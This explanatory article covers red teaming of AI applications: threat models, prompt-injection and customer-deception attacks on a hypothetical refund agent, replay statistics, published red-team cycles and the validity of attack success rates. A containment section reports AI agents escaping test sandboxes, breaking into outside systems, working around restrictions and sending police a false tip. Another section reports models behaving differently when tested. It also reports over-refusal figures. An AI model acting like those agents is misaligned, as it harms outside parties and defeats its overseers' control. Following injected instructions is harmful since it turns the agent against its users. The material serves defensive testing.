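# Iterative red teaming of AI applications: attack success rate as evidence, and automated attacks combined with human scenario testing

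## What is attacked when an AI application is red-teamed

Red teaming is the practice of attacking a system, with its owner's permission, to find and fix its weaknesses before a real attacker uses them. *STAR* (2024), a paper on red teaming language models, applies the term to any method that probes a system adversarially. Unlike an ordinary user, the tester wants the system to misbehave. Most attacks on an AI product are ordinary text, such as chat messages, emails and web pages. Testers usually work in rounds of attacking, fixing and checking.

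*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for the Prussian forces and red ones for the enemy. In the Cold War simulations that the RAND Corporation ran for the US government, the red team played the Soviet Union. The National Security Agency brought the idea into computer security in the 1980s, when it used red teams to assess classified systems. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a red team as a group authorised to emulate an adversary's attack on an organisation, which also has the job of showing what works for the defenders.

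Language models became a serious target of red teaming in 2022. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang et al., 2022) used one model to attack another. The attacking model wrote half a million opening questions, a large chatbot answered them, and a classifier (a program that sorts text, here into offensive and inoffensive) flagged 18,444 of the answers. Later that year, Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) reported on 38,961 attacks by 324 US crowdworkers, who were paid to talk an AI assistant into saying something harmful. The workers reported success about 35% of the time. But when three reviewers reread each of 1,000 sampled attacks, they and the original attackers often disagreed about which ones had worked. Their agreement was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

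### The model and the application around it

Ganguli and colleagues attacked a general-purpose assistant and noted that companies also put language models inside larger products. A model takes in text and produces text. An AI application is a deployed product that combines a model with instructions, data sources, tools, filters and permissions. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft's red team, likewise distinguishes "models" from "systems", which are the copilots, plugins and apps that companies build around models.

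An attack on a model may reveal little about the application built on it, and an attack on the application may reveal little about the model. In one of Microsoft's cases, a video-processing application contained an outdated software component that a malicious video file could use to reach internal resources. No test of the model would have found that flaw. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes direct attacks on Google's Gemini models and notes that the deployed products have further guardrails, which change how often the same attacks succeed. Majumdar and colleagues criticise AI red teaming for spending most of its effort on models and too little on the systems around them.

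For example, a travel company might run a refund assistant that chats with customers, looks up bookings, reads emails sent to the support address, and can issue refunds of up to $200 without human approval.

The application's system prompt, the text that the developer puts in front of every conversation, states the refund rules. An attacker can try to override those rules, or to make the assistant recite them, which would show a dishonest customer which excuse to use. Extracting a prompt can be easy. According to NIST's guide to attacks on machine learning (2025), a small fixed set of queries extracted more than 60% of prompts for some combinations of model and dataset.

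Retrieved data is whatever the application fetches while it works, here bookings and emails. The model receives this data in the same stream of text as its instructions and cannot reliably tell the two apart, so anyone who can get text into the support inbox can try to give the assistant instructions. NIST compares this flaw to the one behind SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands into a web form.

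Tools are functions that the surrounding software runs when the model calls for them. The refund assistant has one for searching bookings, one for reading emails and one for paying refunds. An attacker who can get the model to call the refund tool can obtain money, so testers have to watch the tool calls as well as the conversation. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on agents (models that act through tools) in more than 50 simulated services. Agents built on two common frameworks, the OpenAI Agents SDK and Google ADK, often carried out a harmful action before refusing. Someone who read only the refusal would have recorded the attack as a failure.

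Filters are separate programs that screen what goes into the model or comes out of it. An attacker can try to word an attack so that the filter misses it. Many filters are language models too, and NIST warns that they may share weaknesses with the model they monitor.

Permissions are limits that ordinary code enforces, such as the $200 ceiling. Persuading the model doesn't change them, so they limit the damage a fooled model can do. If the refund tool accepts any card number because customers' old cards expire, an email that fools the model can make it send money to a stranger. If the tool could pay only the card that made the booking, the same email might still fool the model, but the stranger would get nothing. NIST suggests designing applications on the assumption that the model will sometimes do what an attacker wants.

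### Attacks and attackers

A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its rules forbid. Direct prompt injection is a broader term for attacks in which the user deliberately gives the model malicious input, and Shi and colleagues count jailbreaks as one type. In indirect prompt injection, the malicious instructions are in content that the application reads, such as an email or a web page. The user is then innocent and, as NIST notes, often the victim.

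A customer can attack an AI refund desk without doing anything that looks like hacking, for example by lying about having bought insurance. *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour et al., 2025) tested an airline agent running on GPT-4o, now an old model, in 20 scenarios with four runs each. The well-known jailbreak "Do Anything Now" got the agent to take a forbidden action in 35.0% of runs. An automated attacker that read the airline's policy and planned a deception around it succeeded in 70.0%, so a team that tried only the jailbreak would have measured half that success rate.

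The attacks worth testing depend on the threat model, which is a statement of who attacks, what they want, what they can see and change, and how many tries they get. The refund assistant has two attackers.

| | The outsider | The customer |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | A refund on a stranger's booking, paid to the outsider's own card | A refund that the company's rules do not allow |
| Gets in through | Emails to the support address | The chat window |
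| Sees | Only whether the money arrives | Every reply, but neither the system prompt nor the tool calls |
| Can change | The text of those emails | Everything the customer says, reply by reply |
| Tries | Ten emails, after which the company blocks the sender | Ten conversations, after which staff review the account |

Chen and colleagues use the same division. In their indirect threat model, a third party attacks through content while an honest user makes a legitimate request. In their direct threat model, the user is the attacker. They report an attack success rate (ASR), here the share of attacks that achieved their goal. The highest rates for the two kinds of attack were similar, at 55.7% for indirect attacks on agents built on Google ADK and 59.6% for direct attacks on OpenClaw, another agent framework, running the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But direct attacks succeeded more often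 than indirect ones against OpenClaw and Claude Code, while the reverse was true for agents running on Gemini models. The company would therefore learn little about how its refund assistant handles hostile emails by testing it against dishonest customers.

In the same tests, email and messaging services were on average much easier to attack through than payment and travel-booking services. The refund assistant uses both kinds of service, so an outsider would attack through its messages and try to get a payment issued. The averages don't show whether the messaging service or the payment service would determine if such an attack succeeds.

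Researchers have also studied the customer as an attacker. *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (2025) is a benchmark of profit-seeking users in customer service, with tasks that include refunds and travel rebooking. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates customers of an online shop who cannot see the shop's policy and who change their story as the assistant replies. One of them wants a refund as a new gift card, sent to an outside email address without the approval the policy requires. In a variant, the customer completes an honest, unrelated errand before attacking in the same conversation. This raised the failure rate by a further 17%, averaged over six models. A threat model that allows the customer only an opening message would not cover this attack.

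The failures described so far are security failures, which an adversary causes, whereas safety failures happen in ordinary use. In Shi and colleagues' example of a battery, how often it fails by itself is a safety property, and how easily someone can make it fail from a distance is a security property. If an honest traveller with two bookings asks for a refund and the assistant cancels the wrong one, that is a safety failure. Bullwinkel and colleagues instead use "safety" for harmful content, whether or not anyone provoked it, so anyone comparing two red-teaming reports should check which sense each one uses. They also argue that when the same harmful content can appear by accident or through an attack, the accidental case is probably worse, and their team plays ordinary users as well as attackers.

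### How red teaming differs from other tests

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a fixed scoring rule, which makes it easy to compare models. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that benchmarks measure kinds of harm that somebody has already described, whereas red teaming can find new ones but takes far more human effort. The difference is now smaller, since benchmarks such as TACT-Bench include attackers that adapt. But TACT-Bench tests an assistant in a simulated shop, with that shop's 33 tools and policy, so the travel company still has to attack its own product.

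NIST's *penetration testing* entry describes a test in which assessors try to circumvent or defeat a system's security features, typically under specific constraints. For the refund assistant, they would examine the login page and the server. The outsider's email may not defeat any security feature of that kind. The assistant has valid credentials and calls the refund tool as its developers intended, but the money goes to the wrong person. NIST's *red team exercise* entry fits this attack better because it covers attempts to compromise an organisation's business processes, which include paying refunds.

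Ordinary quality testing checks that the assistant does its job for people who use it normally. An assistant that bungles a cancellation fails such a test, but Nakash and colleagues do not count this as a successful attack, because a customer who was trying to cheat would gain nothing from it. They also found that simulated customers who asked for forbidden things without any strategy succeeded in 42.5% of runs against the same airline agent, compared with 70.0% for the planned deceptions. The 42.5% rate is already bad for the airline, but it understates what a determined customer could get.

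### Discovery and measurement

Teams use red teaming to discover what can go wrong or to measure how often it does. Ganguli and colleagues set out to do both at once, as many teams do, but the two purposes call for different designs.

The experiment by Perez and colleagues shows why. The half a million questions they generated with a simple prompt drew offensive replies 3.7% of the time. They then trained the attacking model further, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive replies, and the rate rose above 40%, although the chatbot had not changed. In that run, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible, so the run mostly found the same weakness many times. Neither figure is the chatbot's failure rate, because each depends on how the chatbot was questioned.

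Suppose a tester spends an afternoon posing as a dishonest customer. The tester tries sixty stories, dropping the ones that fail and building on the ones that seem to be working, and gets one refund. The company has now discovered a vulnerability and has a transcript showing how to reach it. But "one in sixty" isn't a useful estimate of anything, because the tester chose each story based on the last, and another tester would have told sixty different ones.

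To measure how often attacks succeed, the company would decide in advance which scenarios to run, how the attacker behaves, how many tries it gets and what counts as success. It would then run every scenario, including those that look hopeless, and count the successes. It would also repeat each one, because the same message can fail once and work the next time. When Bullwinkel's team checked an image generator for gender stereotypes, they sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. Because nobody may leave the plan to follow a promising lead, such a design seldom reveals a kind of failure the team had not thought of.

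Teams often lose track of which of the two they did. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper et al., 2026) argues that many claims that one system is safer than another, or one attack stronger, rest on success rates that nobody can meaningfully compare. A team that quotes the tally from a discovery exercise as if it were a rate can easily make such a claim.

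## How a campaign runs in rounds

A campaign is the whole red-teaming effort. It usually takes several rounds, because a repair may fix only part of a weakness or create another one elsewhere. In most rounds, testers first search freely for weaknesses, then run planned attacks to take measurements and check whether a repair has worked.

### The steps of a round

The travel company could divide the work on its refund assistant like this:

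| Step | Who does it | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and threat model | Product owner and lead tester | Version and settings under test, attackers, limits on the testers, stopping rule |
| Scenarios | Testers, with staff who handle refunds | A task, attacker's goal, entry point and success criterion for each scenario |
| Attack | Testers and automated attackers | Transcript and tool calls of every attempt, including the failures |
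| Judging | A program, or a person who did not write the attack | A verdict on each attempt, with the evidence for it |
| Triage | Testers, developers and product owner | Cause, severity and success rate of each finding |
| Fix | Developers | The change, linked to the finding |
| Confirmation | Testers | Number of replays and successes, plus results on new attacks and ordinary tasks |
| Regression set | Testers | The attack, stored with its scenario and judge |
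| Next targets | Product owner and lead tester | A ranked list of weak or untested areas |

In a small company, one person may fill several of these roles. It still helps if someone other than the developer confirms the fix, because developers tend to test the case they had in mind when they wrote the fix.

The scope should describe the product that customers use. OWASP's *AI security testing*, a guide from a non-profit software-security foundation, recommends testing with the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and settings as in production. Attacks should also go through the application's normal entry points, so that the test includes its filters. For the refund assistant, a hostile email has to arrive through the support inbox. If a tester pastes it straight into the model's input, the test skips any screening the inbox applies. OWASP also advises checking that each control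 works under normal conditions before anyone attacks it. If nobody switched on the $200 ceiling, a $500 refund during a test results mainly from that configuration error, not from the attack.

Scenarios turn the threat model into specific tests. In one, a customer asks the assistant whether the support team has received a hotel's reply. The inbox also holds an email from the outsider, who poses as the company's finance staff and asks for a refund on a stranger's booking. The attack succeeds if the payment records show money going to the outsider's card. Testers can start from public collections of known attacks, but OWASP warns that anything beyond a standard chatbot needs attacks tailored to what would hurt the business. Its example is a car dealer's chatbot that quotes prices.

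The testers then run each attack several times. OWASP recommends testing single messages and long conversations separately, because an assistant that resists attacks in single messages may still fail in a long conversation.

An attack's success is easy to judge when it leaves a trace outside the conversation. A program can check the payment records for the outsider's card, and OWASP considers this kind of check more effective than scanning the assistant's replies. Deciding whether the assistant revealed its refund rules requires a person or another model, and a person should check a sample of that model's verdicts.

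Suppose the finance-staff email succeeds in 10 of 20 runs. At triage, the team may find several causes at once. The filter let the email through, the model followed it, and the refund tool accepted a card unrelated to the booking. Testers can check the refund tool separately by sending it a request directly, without the model. If the tool issues a refund to a stranger's card, it needs fixing however the model behaves. OWASP recommends testing tools this way and notes that a rule that exists only in the system prompt is not enforced against injection.

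For severity, OWASP lists how much the agent can do on its own, whether the effect lasts beyond one session, whether it spreads to other agents, and whether anyone can reverse it. A rare failure can still be severe. The company may also consider its own response, since a successful email does less harm if staff receive an alert and can stop the payment before it leaves the bank. When the owner decides not to fix a finding, the record should include the reason, because the decision may look different once the ceiling rises to $2,000.

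The developers now choose a fix that matches the cause. They could add a line to the system prompt telling the assistant to ignore payment requests in emails, or train a filter to recognise such requests. They could also restrict the refund tool to the card used for the booking, though customers with expired cards would then need another way to receive refunds.

Once the fix holds, the team adds the attack to the regression set and replays it against later versions. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a similar arrangement for whole models. Auditor agents, which are AI models with a large computing budget, look for ways to make another model misbehave and adjust their attempts based on its responses. When the agents expose a gap in the existing tests, OpenAI's researchers validate the finding and turn it into a fixed test for comparing models and trying out remedies.

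Testers choose the next round's targets based on what the last round found and what it left untested. OWASP treats an untested threat as a finding. If the testers never got to email attachments, the report should list them as untested, or a reader may assume the application handled them safely.

### Why one clean replay does not confirm a fix

After the developers change the system prompt, a tester resends the finance-staff email, and no money is transferred. This is weak evidence that the change worked, because the email already failed half the time with the old prompt.

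If an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attack that still worked half the time would fail in all five replays with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Five failures in a row are therefore fairly good evidence that the success rate has fallen below a half, but poor evidence against lower success rates.

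| True success rate | Chance of five clean replays | Clean replays needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

"95% confidence" here means that an attack with that success rate would fail on every replay less than 5% of the time. For small rates, the number of replays needed is roughly 3 divided by the rate.

The 5% row matters most to the travel company, because fixes to a model's behaviour often lower a rate without bringing it to zero. Suppose the new system prompt cut the email's success rate from 50% to 5%. The attack would probably fail in all five replays. But the outsider in the threat model can send ten emails, and if each independently has a 5% chance of working, the probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

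The number of replays should therefore depend on how many tries the attacker gets. If the company wants at most a 10% chance that any of ten emails succeeds, each email may succeed only about 1% of the time, and showing this with 95% confidence takes 285 clean replays. That many is practical with an automated test but usually not when a human has to act out each conversation, which is one reason to prefer fixes in ordinary code. Once the refund tool rejects every card except the one used for the booking, a tester can call it directly and should get the same result every time, so a few well-chosen calls are better evidence than hundreds of emails.

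The calculation assumes that the replays are independent and that only the fix has changed, but either assumption can be wrong without the tester noticing. If the application reuses stored replies, twenty replays may provide no more evidence than one. The travel company blocks a sender after ten emails, so if the tester uses one address, replays from the eleventh onward fail because of the block, whether or not the fix works.

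Testers also have to set the number of replays in advance. A team that keeps replaying until it sees five clean results in a row will get them eventually, even if the fix did nothing. For an attack that works half the time, this takes 62 replays on average.

### Microsoft's break-fix cycle for Phi-3

Microsoft released the Phi-3 family of small language models in April 2024 and later described how it had made them safer. It was testing models rather than an application, and those models are now old, but few companies have published such a clear account of who did what. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) calls the process a "break-fix" cycle.

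The cycle had five stages. The model team assembled safety training data, trained the model on it, and ran automated tests to choose the most promising versions. It passed these to Microsoft's AI Red Team, which worked independently of the model team. The weaknesses that the red team and the automated tests found then shaped the next batch of training data, and the cycle started again.

The red team played two kinds of attacker. A "low-skilled adversary" simply asked for harmful content, in a single message or a longer conversation that GPT-4 conducted automatically. An "intermediate adversary" used well-known jailbreaks, disguised requests with simple encodings, or led up to the harmful request over several messages. Software called PyRIT generated many of the prompts and scored the answers. The red team checked the scores by hand and corrected them where necessary. People also ran the gradually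 escalating conversations by hand.

After several rounds, the models produced on average 75% less harmful content, measured on a set of prompts that the red team had used. Haider and colleagues warn that the underlying percentages are inflated, because the red team wrote those prompts to draw out harmful answers. Part of the training data came from the red team's own reports, so the 75% reduction may be larger than it would be for kinds of attack the test didn't measure. The reduction is good evidence that the cycle repaired the failures it found, but it is harder to say how far the repair carries over to other attacks.

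The cycle also had to avoid making the models refuse too many harmless requests. On XSTest, a public set of 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones, Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of the harmful prompts but also 26.4% of the harmless ones. For the larger Phi-3-medium, the figures were 79.0% and 12.4%. The team behind the refund assistant needs a similar check after every fix, because an assistant that refuses every refund would pass all its security tests.

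A model can still have weaknesses after such a cycle. Phi-3.5-MoE (August 2024), a later model in the series, typically refused direct requests for harmful content and resisted common jailbreaks in the four languages the red team tried. It still produced sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in all four when testers drew it into role-play over several messages.

The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a two-week exercise in which the same red team found several risky behaviours, which developers then targeted in further rounds of training. The team also tried attack strings that an algorithm had tuned against Phi-3-medium, and these did not work on Phi-4. Testing Phi-4 with only those strings would have produced an attack success rate of zero and missed the other problems.

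### OpenAI's loop for the Atlas browser agent

ChatGPT Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can read pages, click and type for the user. Any email or web page it reads may contain an indirect prompt injection, so it is much more exposed than the refund assistant. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes a loop in which software carries out most of the attacks.

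The attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its attacks succeeded. It can send a draft attack to a simulator, which simulates how the browser agent would respond and returns the agent's actions along with its reasoning, which outsiders cannot see. The attacker revises and retests the draft several times before settling on a final version.

In OpenAI's published example, the attacker plants an email in the user's inbox. The user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent reads the planted email, treats it as instructions, and sends the chief executive a resignation letter in the user's name.

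When the attacker found a new class of successful injections, OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against them, focusing on the attacks that currently worked, and released it to all Atlas users. The records of successful attacks also showed weaknesses outside the model, such as in monitoring and the agent's safety instructions. OpenAI can also include techniques that it sees real attackers use in these rounds.

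OpenAI reports that the loop found attack strategies that had not come up in its human red-teaming campaign or in reports from outsiders. Some of these strategies steered the agent through dozens or even hundreds of steps. But the announcement gives no success rates from before and after the retraining, so it is unclear how much safer the update made the agent. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved, and says it aims to make attacks harder and more expensive.

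A travel company could not copy all of this. It probably rents a model that it cannot retrain, and it may see little of the model's reasoning. It can still run an automated attacker against a test copy, and it controls the model's tools and permissions.

### Held-out attacks

Both loops use the attacks that broke a system to repair it, so the system can end up resisting those attacks and little else. Machine-learning researchers call this overfitting, and it happens to handwritten fixes as easily as to trained models.

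Suppose the testers give the developers twelve hostile emails, and the developers notice that all twelve mention a new card. They add a filter that holds back every email containing the phrase "new card". All twelve attacks stop working, so the regression set would show a complete success, but an outsider who writes "updated payment details" still gets through.

To check whether a fix works beyond the attacks it was based on, testers can withhold some attacks from the developers who write it. With sixteen emails, for example, they could share twelve and use the other four only to confirm the fix. If the attack success rate falls from 50% to 2% on the twelve known emails but only to 40% on the four held-out ones, the fix mostly works only against those twelve. The held-out emails need to use different types of attack from the known ones, because even a shallow fix will stop light rewordings.

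Once the developers have read the transcript of a held-out attack that succeeded, that attack belongs in the regression set, and the testers need a new one. A static attack written before the fix cannot probe the fix itself, so at least one tester should know what changed and try to get around it, as Shi and colleagues did for Gemini by adapting attacks to each defence.

### When to stop a round

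Results are hard to interpret when a round ends because the testers are tired or the numbers look good. The scope document should include different stopping rules for the free search and the planned measurement.

The measurement ends when testers have run every scenario the planned number of times. OWASP recommends setting the minimum coverage in advance, including which parts of the application to test and how deeply.

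Free search has no natural end, so teams commonly set a limit, such as Microsoft's two weeks for Phi-4. They can also stop when testing no longer finds new causes of failure, for example after two days without one. Counting causes is better than counting successful attacks, because an automated attacker can produce hundreds of successes from one weakness, as happened with the "invisible" questions of Perez and colleagues. The number of successes would then keep rising long after the search had stopped being useful.

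Whenever an attack reaches a real customer, a real payment or a system outside the test, the testers must stop and deal with that first.

### Containing an agent under test

An agent that fails a test may already have sent real money, whereas a chatbot would only have produced bad text. The travel company therefore needs a test copy of its assistant with invented bookings, card numbers that cannot receive payments, and an inbox that cannot send external mail. The tools should otherwise behave like the real ones.

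In 2026 several leading AI companies found that their containment had failed. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of outside organisations. The models' task was to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. They had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing partner had left the connection open. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

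Anthropic at first considered this closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which seemed to believe that everything they encountered was part of the exercise. In September, after finding a fourth incident that its first search had missed and reading the transcripts more closely, Anthropic withdrew much of that explanation. It concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly. The company could revise its account because it had kept full records, including those of runs that had seemed unremarkable.

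Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out the company's new precautions, which carry over well to smaller tests. Testers should run cybersecurity evaluations in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access by default, and verify the isolation before every evaluation. They should make sure the task is solvable, because an agent that cannot reach its target often looks for another way. The prompt should state what is off limits as an instruction ("You should not access the internet") rather than as a claim about the environment, which may be false. A monitor should watch the run live and end it if the agent leaves the agreed scope.

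More cases followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that submitted forms on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, used a software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. In one case, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, a model working through example tasks on random web pages sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide. Its instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. Anthropic discovered the tip more than two months later.

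Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all internal evaluations until it could show that its safeguards and monitoring were reliable, The Tribune reports in *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. It dropped some public evaluations and moved others offline. By mid-November it had real-time monitoring for web-search tests that still needed a connection, according to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*.

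The incidents also became regression tests. Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution, so it built one. In a simulated version, Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the most worrying incident, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time. This is a large improvement, but one clean replay would have been weak evidence of it, because a model that fails about 30% of the time still passes a single run about 70% of the time.

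An agent may behave differently in a sealed test because the setting is artificial. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six made the right decision less often in the tests than in the real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose did. Its results shifted substantially in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the opposite direction when it was wrong. The study did not involve hostile emails, so the attack success rate measured for the refund assistant could be too high or too low. OpenAI found that models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so a sealed test is more trustworthy for comparing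 two versions of the assistant than for predicting how often a real attack will work.

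## What attack success rate counts

Suppose the travel company has finished the first measured round on its refund assistant. The testers wrote 40 scenarios, prepared 25 attacks for each and ran every attack once, for a total of 1,000 attempts. Thirty attempts succeeded, spread over six of the 40 scenarios.

Dividing successes by attempts gives an attack success rate of 3%. Dividing the six scenarios by all 40 gives 15%. Both figures are correct, and people call both "attack success rate". A manager who saw 3% in one report and 15% in the next might think the assistant had become five times easier to attack, when only the method of calculation had changed.

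### What a rate has to specify

The numerator and denominator are only part of the definition. The other choices in this table can change the result too.

| Part of the definition | Round one | Another reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|
| Numerator | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
| Denominator | All 1,000 attempts | Only the attacks that reached the model |
| Attack distribution | 25 prepared attacks per scenario, with every scenario counting equally | Scenarios weighted by how often they occur in real traffic |
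| Success criterion | The payment records show a forbidden refund | The model calls the refund tool, whether or not money moves |
| Attempt budget | One try for the 3%, 25 tries for the 15% | Ten tries, as in the threat model |
| System configuration | Same model version, prompts, filters and tools as in production | Filters switched off |

If the inbox filter stopped 250 hostile emails before the model read them, the model would face only 750 attacks, and 30 successes would make a rate of 4%. That figure describes the model behind the filter, while 3% describes the whole application. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 uses a denominator of this kind for browser agents. Models take different routes through the test websites and encounter different numbers of planted injections, so Anthropic divides the successes by the attacks that each model encountered. This is a sensible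 way to compare how models react to an attack, but it gives a model no credit for being cautious enough to avoid a hostile page.

The attack success rate also depends on what counts as success. If the model wrongly called the refund tool in 50 of 1,000 attempts, and the code behind the tool rejected 20 of those calls, attackers fooled the model 5% of the time and got money 3% of the time. A developer working on the system prompt needs the 5% figure, while the finance department needs the 3% figure.

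### The probability behind the rate

The company mainly wants to use those 1,000 attempts to predict how the assistant would fare against the next 1,000. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore treat a measured rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, which nobody can observe directly.

In the refund example, each scenario *i* has its own probability *pᵢ* that an attack of the planned kind succeeds against the assistant as configured. The 3% estimates the average of *pᵢ* over all 40 scenarios, but individual scenarios can differ widely from that average. If the six weak scenarios had 12, 8, 5, 3, 1 and 1 successes, the estimates of *pᵢ* would range from 48% in the weakest scenario to 4% in the last two, and would be zero in the other 34.

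Chouldechova and colleagues compare this with a drug trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the old one. Doctors want to draw a conclusion about future patients, so they ask whether the difference could be due to chance. But if the researchers had followed one group for two years and the other for three, the comparison would be invalid however many patients they enrolled, because one rate would estimate two-year survival and the other three-year survival.

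The paper gives two conditions that are together sufficient for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. The first is conceptual coherence: the underlying probabilities must be worth comparing. The second is measurement validity: the measured rates must be good estimates of those probabilities, so the test cases have to represent the attacks of interest and the judge has to recognise success. Either condition can fail even when the confidence interval is narrow.

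Chouldechova and colleagues ask for a threat model that makes the underlying probability precise. It should include exact success criteria, the conditions the attacker works under, and a distribution over the attacker's goals. Teams often leave out the distribution. The company's threat model, for example, includes what the outsider and the customer each want, but not how often either turns up.

This matters when someone compares the two. Suppose half the scenarios involve the outsider's emails and half involve dishonest customers, and that 24 of the 30 successes came from emails. The emails succeeded four times as often, but that may be because the testers wrote better emails than customer stories, rather than because the assistant is more vulnerable to emails. Chouldechova and colleagues make the same objection to studies that rank types of harm by success rate, since the tests for one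 type may have been much harder than those for another. If both sets of scenarios reflected attacks in real traffic, the comparison would show which kind of attack succeeds more often in practice.

### Best of 392 against a single try

Their main example of an incoherent comparison comes from a 2023 paper by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues, who tested two ways of jailbreaking Meta's Llama 2. Huang's method, Generation Exploitation, had a success rate of 0.89, compared with 0.31 for the established method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG).

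GCG adds a string of characters to a harmful request and adjusts the string over 500 steps. Huang's team then sampled one answer per request from the model. Generation Exploitation keeps the request unchanged and varies the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model picks words. The team tried 49 settings and sampled eight answers under each, or 392 per request. A scoring model selected the most harmful-looking answer, and the judge assessed only that one.

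Generation Exploitation therefore had 392 chances to succeed, while GCG had one. If a request produces a harmful answer 1% of the time, the probability of at least one harmful answer in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also count GCG as successful if any of 392 strings from its 500 steps worked.

They also checked whether the sampling settings made the model more vulnerable, by sampling 49 answers to each of 100 harmful requests under each setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed near 20%, except under the most random settings. But the share of requests with at least one harmful answer in 49 rose as the settings became more random, because the successes were spread over more requests. For example, if one of two requests succeeds 40% of the time and the other never does, the average is 20%, and 49 tries at each will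 get a harmful answer to only one of them. If each succeeds 20% of the time, the average is the same, but 49 tries at each will almost certainly get harmful answers to both.

Much of the apparent success of jailbreaks may therefore come from repeated tries. Junjie Chu and colleagues (2024) compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, allowing the jailbreaks about 50 tries per request but giving the plain, undisguised requests only one. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 plain requests to one of the safest models in that study, the smallest Llama 2 chat model, 50 times each with very random sampling. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was harmful. The best jailbreak in Chu's study reached 88% on that model, and most of the others were below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so 83% and 88% are not strictly comparable. Still, anyone who reports a jailbreak's success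 over many tries should show that it beats repeating the plain request.

For the refund assistant, the baseline would be a plain email asking for the refund, sent as many times as the one forged to look like it came from finance staff. If the plain email succeeds just as often, the developers shouldn't spend time on a filter for forged finance emails.

The same name can refer to different rates in different papers. Suppose that, out of ten scenarios, attack A works in three and attack B works in three others. Some papers would report a "Top-1" rate of 60%, the share of scenarios in which at least one attack works, while others would report 30%, the success rate of the best single attack. Both rates tend to rise when testers have more attacks to choose from. The second can also overstate how well the best attack works if testers chose it using the same scenarios they report, because some of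 its lead may be luck.

### Test cases that break no rule

Chu and colleagues intended each of their 160 requests to violate a large AI company's usage policy. Even without a jailbreak and with only one try, 31% to 52% of the requests succeeded, depending on the model, and in some categories 80% to 94% did. So either the models were very unsafe or many of the requests were harmless.

Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found many harmless ones. The "adult content" category included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which the policies don't forbid a model to answer on any reasonable reading. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy in one case, arguably in seven and clearly not in two. Many of the ten asked whether the model *could* do something forbidden, and saying yes is not the same as doing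 it. Llama 3 refused the one request that would clearly violate the policy to answer. Chu's finding that jailbreaks defeated the ban on political activities more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 is therefore weak evidence about either model.

The travel company could make this mistake by writing scenarios from an old refund policy. Suppose two of the 34 scenarios without a success involve a refund that the current policy allows. The assistant would correctly pay the refund in all 50 attempts at these two scenarios. If the judge also used the old policy, it would count those refunds as successful attacks, and the rate would rise from 3% to 8%. When a scenario succeeds on almost every attempt, somebody should check the scenario before the developers try to fix the assistant.

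### The same competition counted in different ways

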